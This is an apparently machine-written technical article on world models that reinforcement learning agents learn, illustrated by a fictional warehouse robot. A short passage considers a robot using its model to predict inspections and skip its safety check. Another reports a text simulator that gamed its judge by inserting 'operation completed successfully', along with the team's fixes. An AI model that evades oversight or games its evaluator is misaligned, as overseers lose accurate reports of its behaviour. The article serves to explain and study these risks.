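# World models that reinforcement learning agents learn for themselves: accuracy, planning, deception and safety checks

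## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a particular action. It takes the present situation and a possible action as input, and outputs either the next situation or a probability for each situation that could come next. Engineers can write a world model by hand, but an agent can also learn one from its own experience. Many agents do this in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

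In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Craik to Dyna, a system Richard Sutton introduced in 1990 that learned a model, planned with it and acted in one loop. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber's early version paired a controller with a world model, a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. People now also apply the term to video generators and much else, and the Shanghai team finds no consensus on what it means. In reinforcement learning, the term usually has a narrower meaning, which *World Models* gives as a learned function that predicts the next state, together with a predictor of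 reward.

### A warehouse robot

A robot carries goods from one end of a warehouse to the other. It can take a short aisle, which earns a reward of 10 per trip, or a long aisle, which earns 8. The short aisle runs past a doorway, and with probability 0.02 a person steps out of it into the robot's path. The robot cannot brake in time. A collision costs 200, which comes off the reward for the trip. The long aisle has no doorway and no such risk. Before each trip the robot must also do a safety check of its brakes and sensors, which takes time and earns nothing, and an inspector sometimes observes whether it does. (The numbers are fictional. Within the fiction 0.02 is the true probability, and the robot does not know it.)

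Seven terms describe the robot's problem:

- The state, *s*, is the complete situation of the environment at one moment, including the person behind the door.
- An observation, *o*, is what the agent's sensors pick up of the state, such as a camera image of the aisle.
- An action, *a*, is something the agent can do at one step, such as entering the short aisle.
- The reward, *r*, is the number the agent receives after a step.
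- The policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the environment moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

This set-up is a Markov decision process when the agent can see the whole state. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all future steps. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

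The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the agent looks. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also calculates that an agent with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second has a horizon of about two seconds. A harm that arrives a minute later has almost no effect on that agent's choices, however well its model predicts the harm.

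### What the model estimates

A world model is an estimate, P̂(s′ | s, a), of the environment's true transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which the agent cannot access. The agent fits the estimate to its record of what followed each action. In the warehouse, one of the true probabilities is the chance that a person steps out when the robot enters the short aisle. The model's estimate of that chance may be 0.02, 0.001 or any other value, depending on the data. If the agent repeatedly feeds the predicted state back into the model as the new present, it gets a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted steps, each built on the one before.

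A predictor can fit the recorded data very well and still wrongly estimate what the agent's own actions would do. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) expresses this difference in causal notation. The model should estimate the outcome given do(A = a), meaning that someone sets the action to *a*, and not just the outcome in the recorded cases where *a* happened to occur. For example, if human dispatchers used to steer the robot and sent it down the short aisle only when they could see that the room behind the doorway was empty, the log would contain almost no collisions. A predictor fitted to that log would match it well but badly underestimate the collision risk for a robot that picks the aisle without the dispatchers' view. An agent that learns from its own trials largely avoids this problem, because its actions depended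 only on what it had observed.

People often confuse world models with policies and value functions. A policy maps a situation to an action. A world model maps a situation and an action to a consequence, so an engineer can query it about actions that the policy would never pick. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a value function compresses the expected future return into a number. That is enough to rank the two aisles, but the number for the short aisle combines the 10 and the collision, and a low value doesn't show whether the danger is a person or a wet floor. One neural network may do all three jobs with shared parameters. The paper still treats them separately because unsafe behaviour can start in the prediction, the objective or the choice of action, and each fault needs a different repair.

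The third neighbour is the hand-written simulator. The people who write one can state the assumptions under which its equations hold, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) states that current visual world models sample from the distribution of patterns in their training data and do not solve for how a physical system evolves. So a hand-written simulator correctly predicts how boxes fall in a warehouse that nobody ever filmed, and a learned model might not. But no equation gives the rate at which people come through a particular doorway, so an engineer has to get it from data.

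### What the robot cannot see

The robot's camera shows a closed door, and the image is the same whether or not a person is behind it. Researchers call this partial observability, and they model it by extending the Markov decision process to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has transition probabilities and an observation model, P(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of each observation *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) treats both the transition probabilities and the observation model as things the agent has to learn.

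With both in hand, an agent can maintain a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. After an action and a new observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the transition model to update the old belief for the action, and the first factor corrects the result using the sensor reading. For example, a robot is in a corridor of four bays, with doors at bays 1 and 2, and is equally likely to be at any bay. It sees a door, so bays 1 and 2 each get probability one half. It rolls forward one bay, which moves the belief to bays 2 and 3. It sees a door again, and bay 3 has none, so the robot is at bay 2. The robot could not have worked this out from the two images without the transition model.

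Exact updating of this kind is "wildly intractable", in Murphy's phrase, in any large environment, so practical agents approximate it. Some keep the last few camera frames. Others use a recurrent network to carry a running summary from step to step, and treat that summary as the state. This is the latent state, *z*, a compressed description of the situation that the model computes from past observations and actions. Most modern world models predict the next latent state from the current one, but they differ in the architecture and training objective that produce these states.

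The information that a world model discards through compression matters for safety. *World Models* observes that a model need not reproduce the world in full, only what suffices for useful prediction and control, but what suffices depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose between safe actions. A light in the window of the warehouse door might be such a variable. If no collision occurred in training, the light never helped to predict a reward, so training a model only to predict rewards would not lead it to keep information about the light.

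### Agents with and without a model

An agent can also do without an explicit model. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state. After every real step it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Collisions lower the estimate for the short aisle, but the agent never stores the probability that a person steps out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "direct reinforcement learning" as another name for the model-free approach. A model-based agent first fits P̂ and a reward predictor, then computes its policy from them, usually alternating between the two steps as more data come in.

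The main argument for learning a model first is that the agent needs fewer samples from the world. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2023) explain in *High-accuracy model-based reinforcement learning, a survey* that a basic model-free learner uses each sample once, while a model-based learner uses it to build a model and can then plan with that model as often as it likes. Model-free methods may need millions of samples. These are easy to collect in a video game, but in the warehouse a model-free robot learns about the doorway by hitting people, on one in every fifty trips down the short aisle. A model can learn the same probability from footage of the doorway with no robot present, because the footage doesn't need rewards attached. Plaat and colleagues add that an agent can undo a step inside its model and try another, which it cannot do in the world.

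However, planning with a world model depends on the model being accurate. Large neural networks overfit when data are scarce, so learning an accurate model may take many samples, which reduces the number saved by using one. Plaat and colleagues concede that model-free methods sometimes find better policies, since they have no model whose errors could bias their choice of action.

The line between model-based and model-free methods is not sharp. Dyna trained one policy on both real and predicted steps. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland and colleagues (2020) count a method as model-based even when a programmer supplied the model, if the agent also learns a value function or a policy. A chess program with built-in rules therefore qualifies if it learns either one. Murphy cites a proof that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have implicitly learned a world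 model.

### Three uses of a model

An agent can plan with its model at run time. Before each action, it compares the rollouts of several candidate plans, takes the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches through a learned model in this way. Planning at run time is slow, but Murphy notes that it lets the agent switch to a new reward function without learning the model again. If the warehouse raised the penalty for a collision, the robot's next plan could take account of it.

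An agent can also train a policy on predicted experience. For Dreamer 4, a recent example, developers trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded human play of the video game Minecraft, including the players' keyboard and mouse actions. They first trained a policy to copy the human players, then improved it entirely on rollouts, with no further play in the real game. Wang and colleagues observe that such a policy may never use the model after release but can still carry the model's biases. An auditor who examined the finished robot might therefore find no world model in it, even though the robot habitually takes the short aisle because it was trained with an erroneous model.

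Finally, a model can be used to evaluate another system's actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how the rollouts used to train a policy can also be used to verify or rank candidate behaviour before a robot carries it out. However, a model that works well for training a policy is not necessarily reliable for evaluating one. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats it as a separate and open question whether a world model can predict if a robot policy would complete its task under realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues stress that much depends on the model being independent of the system it evaluates. A model trained on the same logs as the robot may have missed the same doorway.

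### Two safety questions

Errors in the model can lead the planner to choose a dangerous path. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in the controls leaves too little time to stop. High average accuracy is weak protection against such failures, because a warehouse model that never includes a person in the doorway is still right about nearly every trip. The Shanghai team warns that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training dataset, so the model's errors tend to occur where they do the most harm.

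An accurate world model could also help a robot deceive people. The robot's environment includes the people who inspect it, so a model that predicts well when people will step out of doorways may also come to predict when an inspector will check on the robot. A robot with such a model can work out, before a trip, whether anyone will notice if it skips the safety check. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a study of deception in language models, lists three requirements for strategic deception: situational awareness (knowledge of what one is and of whether one is being tested), goal-directed behaviour, and theory of mind (the ability to represent what others believe). An accurate world model could supply much of the first and third, but it does not supply the goal. A robot with no incentive to skip the check can predict the inspector's rounds perfectly without using that knowledge to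 do harm.

In practice, addressing one of the two questions can make the other harder to address. If the model fails to predict the person in the doorway, the obvious remedy is to train it on more footage of people moving around the warehouse, but the model would also learn from that footage how the inspector moves.

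## Training a world model from experience

The warehouse robot begins with a model whose predictions are guesses. It improves the model in a loop:

1. The robot makes some trips with its current policy.
2. It stores every step (the observation, the action and the reward) in a replay buffer, a large record of past experience.
3. A training algorithm draws sequences from the buffer and adjusts the model so that its predictions come closer to what happened.
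4. The algorithm uses the model to improve the policy, by planning or by training on rollouts.
5. The robot acts with the improved policy, which may take it into situations that the buffer does not yet contain, and the loop starts again.

The loop comes from Sutton's Dyna (1990). Many current systems run the steps at the same time, so the model trains on old trips while the robot makes new ones.

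Step 3 doesn't specify what the model should predict, which is the main choice. A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, most of which don't matter to the robot. Training pushes a model to keep a fact only if keeping it lowers the prediction error. By choosing the prediction target, designers therefore also choose, often without noticing, which facts about the warehouse the model may leave out.

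### Predicting observations

The most direct target is the next observation, which for the robot is the next camera image. The Dreamer agents, a line that began in 2019, learn in this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model with six parts:

- The sequence model, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), carries a memory *h* from one step to the next.
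- The encoder, q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), compresses the current image into a short code *z*, with the memory as context.
- The dynamics predictor, p(zₜ | hₜ), estimates the same code from the memory alone, without the image.
- The reward predictor, p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ), estimates the reward.
- The continue predictor, p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ), estimates whether the episode goes on.
- The decoder, p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ), reconstructs the image from the memory and the code.

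The memory and the code together make up the latent state. A rollout has no images to encode, so the dynamics predictor supplies the codes there. At each step, training tries to lower the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

whose three terms are

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

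The prediction loss, L_pred, is high when the model gave a low probability to the image, reward or continuation that occurred. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") marks a part that training holds fixed. So L_dyn adjusts the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep adjusts the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

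Suppose a person steps out in the short aisle. The encoder has the image, so its code can include the person. If the dynamics predictor had given that code a probability of 0.001, L_dyn is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and training raises the probability. L_rep instead pushes the encoder to leave the person out, since that makes the code easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues guard against empty codes by giving L_rep a small weight and using the "max" to switch both divergence terms off below 1 nat. Even so, the pressure to get the person right is weak. The correct probability of 0.02 would have given a loss of 3.9 nats, which is 3 nats lower, but this happens on only one trip in fifty, so the average reduction is 0.06 nats per trip.

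Predicting observations is useful because the model can learn from every frame, including frames that carry no reward. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, stopping either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state, and found that its performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The agent trains its policy on 16-step rollouts, and a second network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond them. With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data, after nine days on one graphics processor.

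Such a model tends to lose small details. The reconstruction error covers the whole image, so a warning lamp a few pixels wide adds almost nothing to it. Hafner and colleagues point out that complex 3D scenes need strong compression because they contain details unnecessary for control, while some games need weak compression because single pixels may matter. They found one setting that works for both, but they judged it by task score. Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can conceal wrong physics, which is also a risk for the people who check the model.

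*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A tokenizer first learns to compress and reconstruct video frames. A dynamics model then learns to predict the compressed frames from past frames and actions, starting each frame from noise and cleaning it up in four passes. To test the model, a human player attempted 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, which hallucinated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's context is six times longer than its predecessors' but still covers only 9.6 seconds. A warehouse model with the same limit would have no record of a person who walked behind a shelf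 ten seconds ago.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero doesn't predict images at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function computes a policy and a value from each hidden state. In training, the model starts from a stored situation and follows the next five actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up its errors along the way:

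L = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward observed at step *k*. In board games, the value target is the final result, and in Atari it is the rewards from the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The policy target is the move probabilities that the agent's tree search produced. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. No term refers to the observation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment.

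Training a world model from experience has worked very well for games. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which had the rules built in, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for why it can work. When an agent evaluates a policy π, it repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which updates a value function *v* by looking one step ahead:

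T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pairing of the two. The models are then interchangeable for planning with those policies and functions, so an agent with a small network can use whichever is easier to learn. Grimm and colleagues also proved that fitting the transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the network could have represented. A small network trained to predict everything may therefore be worse for planning than one trained to predict only what is relevant to planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as ignoring aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

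The trouble is that rewards so far define the task, which is how a model can lose the light at the warehouse door. Suppose the light is a lamp that comes on when someone is behind the door. The lamp is on during one in ten of the robot's trips down the short aisle, and on a fifth of those trips the person steps out, which gives the 0.02 from before. After forty trips the robot has seen the lamp lit four times, and nobody has stepped out yet. (The chance of forty trips without a collision is 45%.) Every trip earned 10, so the learned value is 10 for "in the aisle, lamp on" and 10 for "in the aisle, lamp off", leaving later trips aside. The true transition probabilities give this update for entering the aisle:

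0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10

A model in which the lamp never lights gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 10 = 10. The two models are value equivalent, and further training on these rewards would never distinguish them.

Now suppose the engineers hear of an accident in another warehouse and correct the value of "lamp on" to 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30. With the true probabilities, the short aisle is now worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6

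which is less than the 8 for the long aisle. The model without the lamp still gives 10, because it never predicts the state whose value changed, and the robot goes on using the short aisle. An agent that plans with a model can switch to a new reward only if the model still predicts the things that the new reward is about.

MuZero is also limited by its deterministic dynamics function, which predicts a single future for each action. A danger with a one-in-fifty chance of occurring can therefore show up only as a somewhat lower value.

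The theory of Grimm and colleagues also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model on more value functions. Each added function that is not a combination of the old ones rules out more of the wrong models. In the warehouse, a single function that gives "lamp on" and "lamp off" different values leaves 0.1 as the only possible probability for the lamp. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, |S| independent value functions and |A| sufficiently different policies leave only the true model. Nobody can train on that many in a real warehouse, but engineers could add a few chosen for safety, for example by making the model predict the distance to the nearest person alongside the reward. They would have to know in advance which ones to add. Leaving out details that don't affect the reward can sometimes be welcome, because a model of this kind does not need to represent the inspector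 if inspections never change the reward.

### Predicting future latent states

A model can also learn to predict its own next latent state, without ever turning it back into an image. *TD-MPC2* (2023), a method for continuous control problems such as moving a robot's joints, does this and learns rewards and values as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the loss:

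L = ‖r̂ₜ − rₜ‖² + ‖Q̂(zₜ, aₜ) − yₜ‖² + ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖²

The first term is the reward error. The second is the value error, where yₜ is a target like the one Q-learning uses. The third compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. According to the book, TD-MPC2 is among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s for continuous control.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learn by predicting latent representations and can do so without rewards. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), a typical JEPA has a state encoder, an action encoder and a predictor, and training minimises the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. An encoder that maps every image to the same point minimises this loss, because the prediction is always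 right, but the model is useless. To prevent this collapse, developers either add a loss term that keeps the representations spread out or compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

The main argument for latent prediction is that it saves a lot of effort by not predicting details no one needs. V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its developers then trained an action-conditioned predictor on a small amount of robot data. According to *RoboJEPA* (2026), the resulting model could plan manipulation tasks for a robot arm without practising them first. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that the model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels.

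*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) explains that JEPAs need not use capacity on visual nuisances such as changing light and shifting backgrounds. That is sensible in most scenes, but in the warehouse a change of light is the only sign that a person is behind the door. A loss term that keeps the representations spread out prevents total collapse, but it doesn't determine which facts the encoder keeps. The encoder can lower its loss by dropping whatever is hard to predict, including people stepping out of doorways.

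Two common design choices add to the risk. *RoboJEPA* keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains only the predictor on robot data. This makes it practical to study how such predictors improve with size, but if the frozen encoder has discarded information about the lamp, training on more warehouse data can't recover it. Standard JEPA predictors are also deterministic, and a predictor that minimises squared error predicts something close to the average of the possible futures. If an aisle is empty in 49 of 50 equally likely futures and has a person in it in the other, the prediction will be close to an empty aisle. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a variant that predicts a distribution of futures, but researchers have so far tried it only in toy experiments.

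### Predicting text

For an agent that works on a computer, most of the environment is text: it issues a command and gets output back. A language world model is a language model that predicts this output. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two such models to cover seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, the terminal, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop operating systems. Screens enter the model as structured text descriptions instead of pixels. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained in three stages:

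1. Continual pre-training. Starting from an existing Qwen model, they trained it to predict the environment's response at each turn, and added texts on law, medicine, industrial control, cybersecurity and other fields. A simulated hospital system needs medical knowledge.
2. Supervised fine-tuning. On 7,094 selected examples, the model learned to reason step by step about what a command would do before predicting the result.
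3. Reinforcement learning. On a pool of 92,308 recorded interactions, another language model scored the predictions for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Program code checked a subset of them as right or wrong. The team weighted the two signals 9 to 1.

On the team's own benchmark of 2,170 real interactions, the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, up from 54.74 without this training. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was close behind at 58.25. On web search, where the content changes constantly, the best score of any model was 37.82.

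The Qwen Team also trained a search agent entirely in fictional worlds that the model generated, and the agent's score on a benchmark of real search tasks rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same number of training steps. The gains depended on careful instructions to the simulator. For agents that use software tools, plain simulation lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5, while simulation with instructions for each task raised it to 36.1.

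Text prediction is attractive for safety because people can read the predictions, and an agent can test an irreversible command on the model without executing it. But *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the computer's state without producing any informative output. A model may therefore correctly predict an empty line after a delete command without representing that the file is gone. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) adds that the full state of a real system may not fit into a prompt, so the model's input may lack the information needed to predict the next output.

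Filtering the training data can also remove facts about the environment. The Qwen Team dropped recordings of graphical interfaces in which the environment had failed, for instance with a server error. They also dropped turns in which a click changed nothing, because such turns teach the model to copy the old screen whatever the action. But server errors and clicks that do nothing happen in real use, and an agent that practises in a simulator without them gets little preparation for them.

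During reinforcement learning, the model also began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, because the judge gave higher scores to predictions that contained them. The team countered this by using the code checks, requiring an exact match when only one output was correct, and showing the judge only the predicted output. Without these measures, the training would have produced a simulator biased towards reporting success, and any agent trained in it would have learned from those reports.

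### Where the data come from

No prediction target helps if the event is not in the data. A robot that collects its own data discovers its mistakes about the short aisle, but slowly, since the chance that 50 trips down that aisle include no collision is 36%. The data also change with the policy. A robot that has come to prefer the long aisle, and explores the short one on only one trip in a hundred, meets a person there once in 5,000 trips. If its model overstates the danger, the robot stays away and the error persists, but if the model understates the danger, the robot goes in and learns of the error through an accident.

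A world model's training loss is an average over the situations in the buffer, so it can be low while the model is badly wrong about a region that the data-collecting policy rarely enters. A developer watching the loss curve wouldn't notice the error. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2026), in *Deep SPI*, call this the out-of-trajectory problem. They address it partly by collecting more varied data in the same total number of steps, running 128 copies of the environment for 8 steps each instead of 8 copies for 128 steps each. This improves coverage of places the policy can reach, but it doesn't make the policy take actions that it avoids.

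A robot can avoid accidents during training by learning from recorded data, and Dreamer 4 learned only from such data. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes of Minecraft, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recorded data alone, and the task takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. However, Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the model makes predictions more slowly than those of earlier Dreamers.

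Most of those recordings did not need labels for the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 of them. On a scale where 0% is a model with no action labels and 100% is a model with all of them, its predictions scored 85% and 100% on two measures of image similarity. The model could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game that it had seen only in video without action labels. For the warehouse, this suggests that a modest number of robot trips might be enough to connect footage of the doorway to the robot's own actions.

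The selection of recordings matters as much as their number. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy to imitate only sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks, but they trained the world model's prediction of future frames on an unselected sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained only on successes learns to predict that actions succeed. For example, a warehouse that kept records only of completed deliveries would train its model on data with no collisions. Hafner and colleagues also withheld the current task from the world model, so that its predictions depend directly on the agent's actions and not on its goal.

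Human demonstrations have a related gap, because skilled operators keep away from danger and their recordings rarely show what happens when a robot gets close to it. Engineers can fill some of the gap by staging dangerous events, for example with a dummy on wheels in the doorway, or by simulating them. The Qwen Team did something similar for software agents by instructing their simulator to produce intermittent errors, incomplete results and partial failures. Training this way raised an agent's average score on MCPMark, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, from 21.5 to 33.8, while training in the simulator without those instructions raised it to 24.6. Staging and simulation only cover hazards that somebody thought of, and a simulated failure is only as realistic as the simulator.

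### Counterfactual world models

Several papers from November 2026 describe ways of learning more from each recorded event. An ordinary world model predicts what would happen if the robot took a given action by generating a new future, including new random events. A counterfactual world model starts from a past trip and predicts how it would have gone if the robot had acted differently but everything outside its control had happened in the same way. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between generating an image and editing one.

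Kim and colleagues write the next state as a function of the state, the action and a noise variable *u* that stands for all the randomness in the environment: s′ = f(s, a, u). The counterfactual model receives a recorded transition as an extra input. It can infer much of *u* from this transition, and it predicts the outcome of another action with the same *u*. It doesn't have to learn how likely each *u* is. They prove that this makes the counterfactual model easier to learn than an ordinary model when the environment is complicated and the effect of the action is comparatively simple.

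Engineers can build a world model that predicts what would have happened under a different action in two ways. If they have a simulator, they can run it twice with the same random numbers but different actions, and train the model on the pairs. Without a simulator, they can train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates each prediction from random noise. They then run the model backwards to find the noise that reproduces the recorded outcome, and run it forwards from that noise with the new action.

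Kim and colleagues tested the second method on the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The counterfactual model changed only the dinosaur and kept the obstacles the same. The learner then compared the real result with the edited ones to separate skill from luck. Over fifteen training runs each, the resulting agents hit an average of 3.77% of obstacles, and agents trained with an ordinary world model hit 7.89%. The spread was 1.15 points for the counterfactual agents and 14.10 for the others, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the gap. Having fewer such runs may matter more to a safety engineer than a better average.

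If a warehouse camera records a person stepping into the short aisle while the robot is in the long one, a counterfactual model can predict the collision that would have happened had the robot taken the short aisle. The robot can learn from the prediction without anyone getting hurt, but the model cannot add a person to a trip on which none appeared.

It also depends on assumptions about what the robot's action affects. *WhatIf* (2026), which applies the idea to robot arms, adds the difference between the two actions' predicted outcomes to the observed outcome, so errors common to both predictions cancel. Objects that neither action affects, according to the model's causal graph, keep their observed outcomes. If the graph leaves out that people react to robots, the person in the edited trip keeps walking even where a real person would have stopped.

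*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a perfect model of the recorded transitions, meaning what followed each action, does not determine what would have happened in an individual case if the agent had acted differently. *WhatIf* reaches the same result. Suppose the robot can sound a horn at the doorway, and the collision rate is 0.02 with or without the horn. The horn may have no effect, so that the same people step out either way. Or it may warn everyone who was about to step out, but draw out an equal number of others who are curious about the noise. An ordinary world model fits both cases equally well, but if a collision happens without the horn, sounding it would have prevented that collision only in the second case.

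The choice of causal model matters little for training a policy. Kim and colleagues prove that exact counterfactuals from any causal model consistent with the environment's transition probabilities give the right policy update on average, and that the choice affects only how noisy the updates are. But an accident investigator who asked the same model a counterfactual question would get an answer that depends partly on an untested assumption about which causal model is correct.

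## Measuring whether the model is accurate enough

Engineers can test whether a world model's predictions are good enough to act on by measuring its error on single predictions, whole rollouts, rare hazards, and situations that a new policy will bring about. They can also check how closely its predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Good results on most of these measures don't guarantee good plans, and a robot using the model could still miss a doorway.

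### One-step error on held-out data

The one-step error is the gap between the model's prediction of the next step and what happens. Engineers measure it on held-out data, meaning recordings that they kept out of training. If the model predicts numbers, such as positions, they usually compute the mean squared error, and if it predicts probabilities, the negative log-likelihood:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ŝ′ᵢ − s′ᵢ‖²

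NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P̂(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Theorists mostly use the total-variation error, which is the largest amount by which the model and the world can differ on the probability of any event:

e(s, a) = ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|

If the true chance that a person steps out is 0.02 and the model's estimate is 0.005, then *e* = 0.015. Engineers don't know the true probabilities, so they can only estimate *e*, for instance by counting outcomes in a situation that recurs often.

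The held-out recordings should be whole trips, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical and a random split of frames would put near-copies of training frames in the test set. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for routes, maps and objects that were absent from training.

A model's error must also be compared with a baseline. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a small latent-prediction model, on a task in which a dot must get through a door between two rooms. The developers' released model had 0.41 times the error of a baseline that predicts no movement. A bad score can come from the test code rather than the model. With the wrong pixel scaling, the same model had 5.1 times the baseline's error, and in Singh's own training runs, a normalisation layer inflated the validation loss by a factor of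 up to 300.

### Error over longer rollouts

To measure rollout error, engineers give the model the start of a held-out recording and the actions that followed, let it predict step after step from its own predictions, and compare the result with the recording. One common measure, for a rollout of *H* steps, is

E(H) = (1/H) Σₕ ( ‖ŝₕ − sₕ‖₁ / ‖sₕ‖₁ )

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the numbers in the state.

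In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), Singh applied this measure to the Robotic World Model, which predicts the joint positions and other body readings of a four-legged robot. Singh trained one version to predict a single step from recorded states, and another on its own rollouts. Over 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the first version had 5.9 times the error of the second, and it did worse on all ten held-out episodes. On two episodes that Singh examined more closely, it also did worse than a predictor that always outputs the training average. But it was slightly more accurate over a single step, though only on six of the ten episodes. An engineer who chose between the two by one-step error might well have picked the version that is much less accurate over seven seconds.

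Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a limit on how fast such errors can grow. If the total-variation error is at most *e* at every step, the predicted and true distributions share at least (1 − e)ᵗ of their probability after *t* steps. With e = 0.01, this minimum is about 37% after 100 steps. Real errors often grow more slowly, because some cancel out.

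### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns one-step error into an error in value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on exploration. Take a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and R that the model predicts correctly, and suppose that the total-variation error is at most *e* in every state. Let V be the policy's true value and V̂ its value according to the model. Then

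|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

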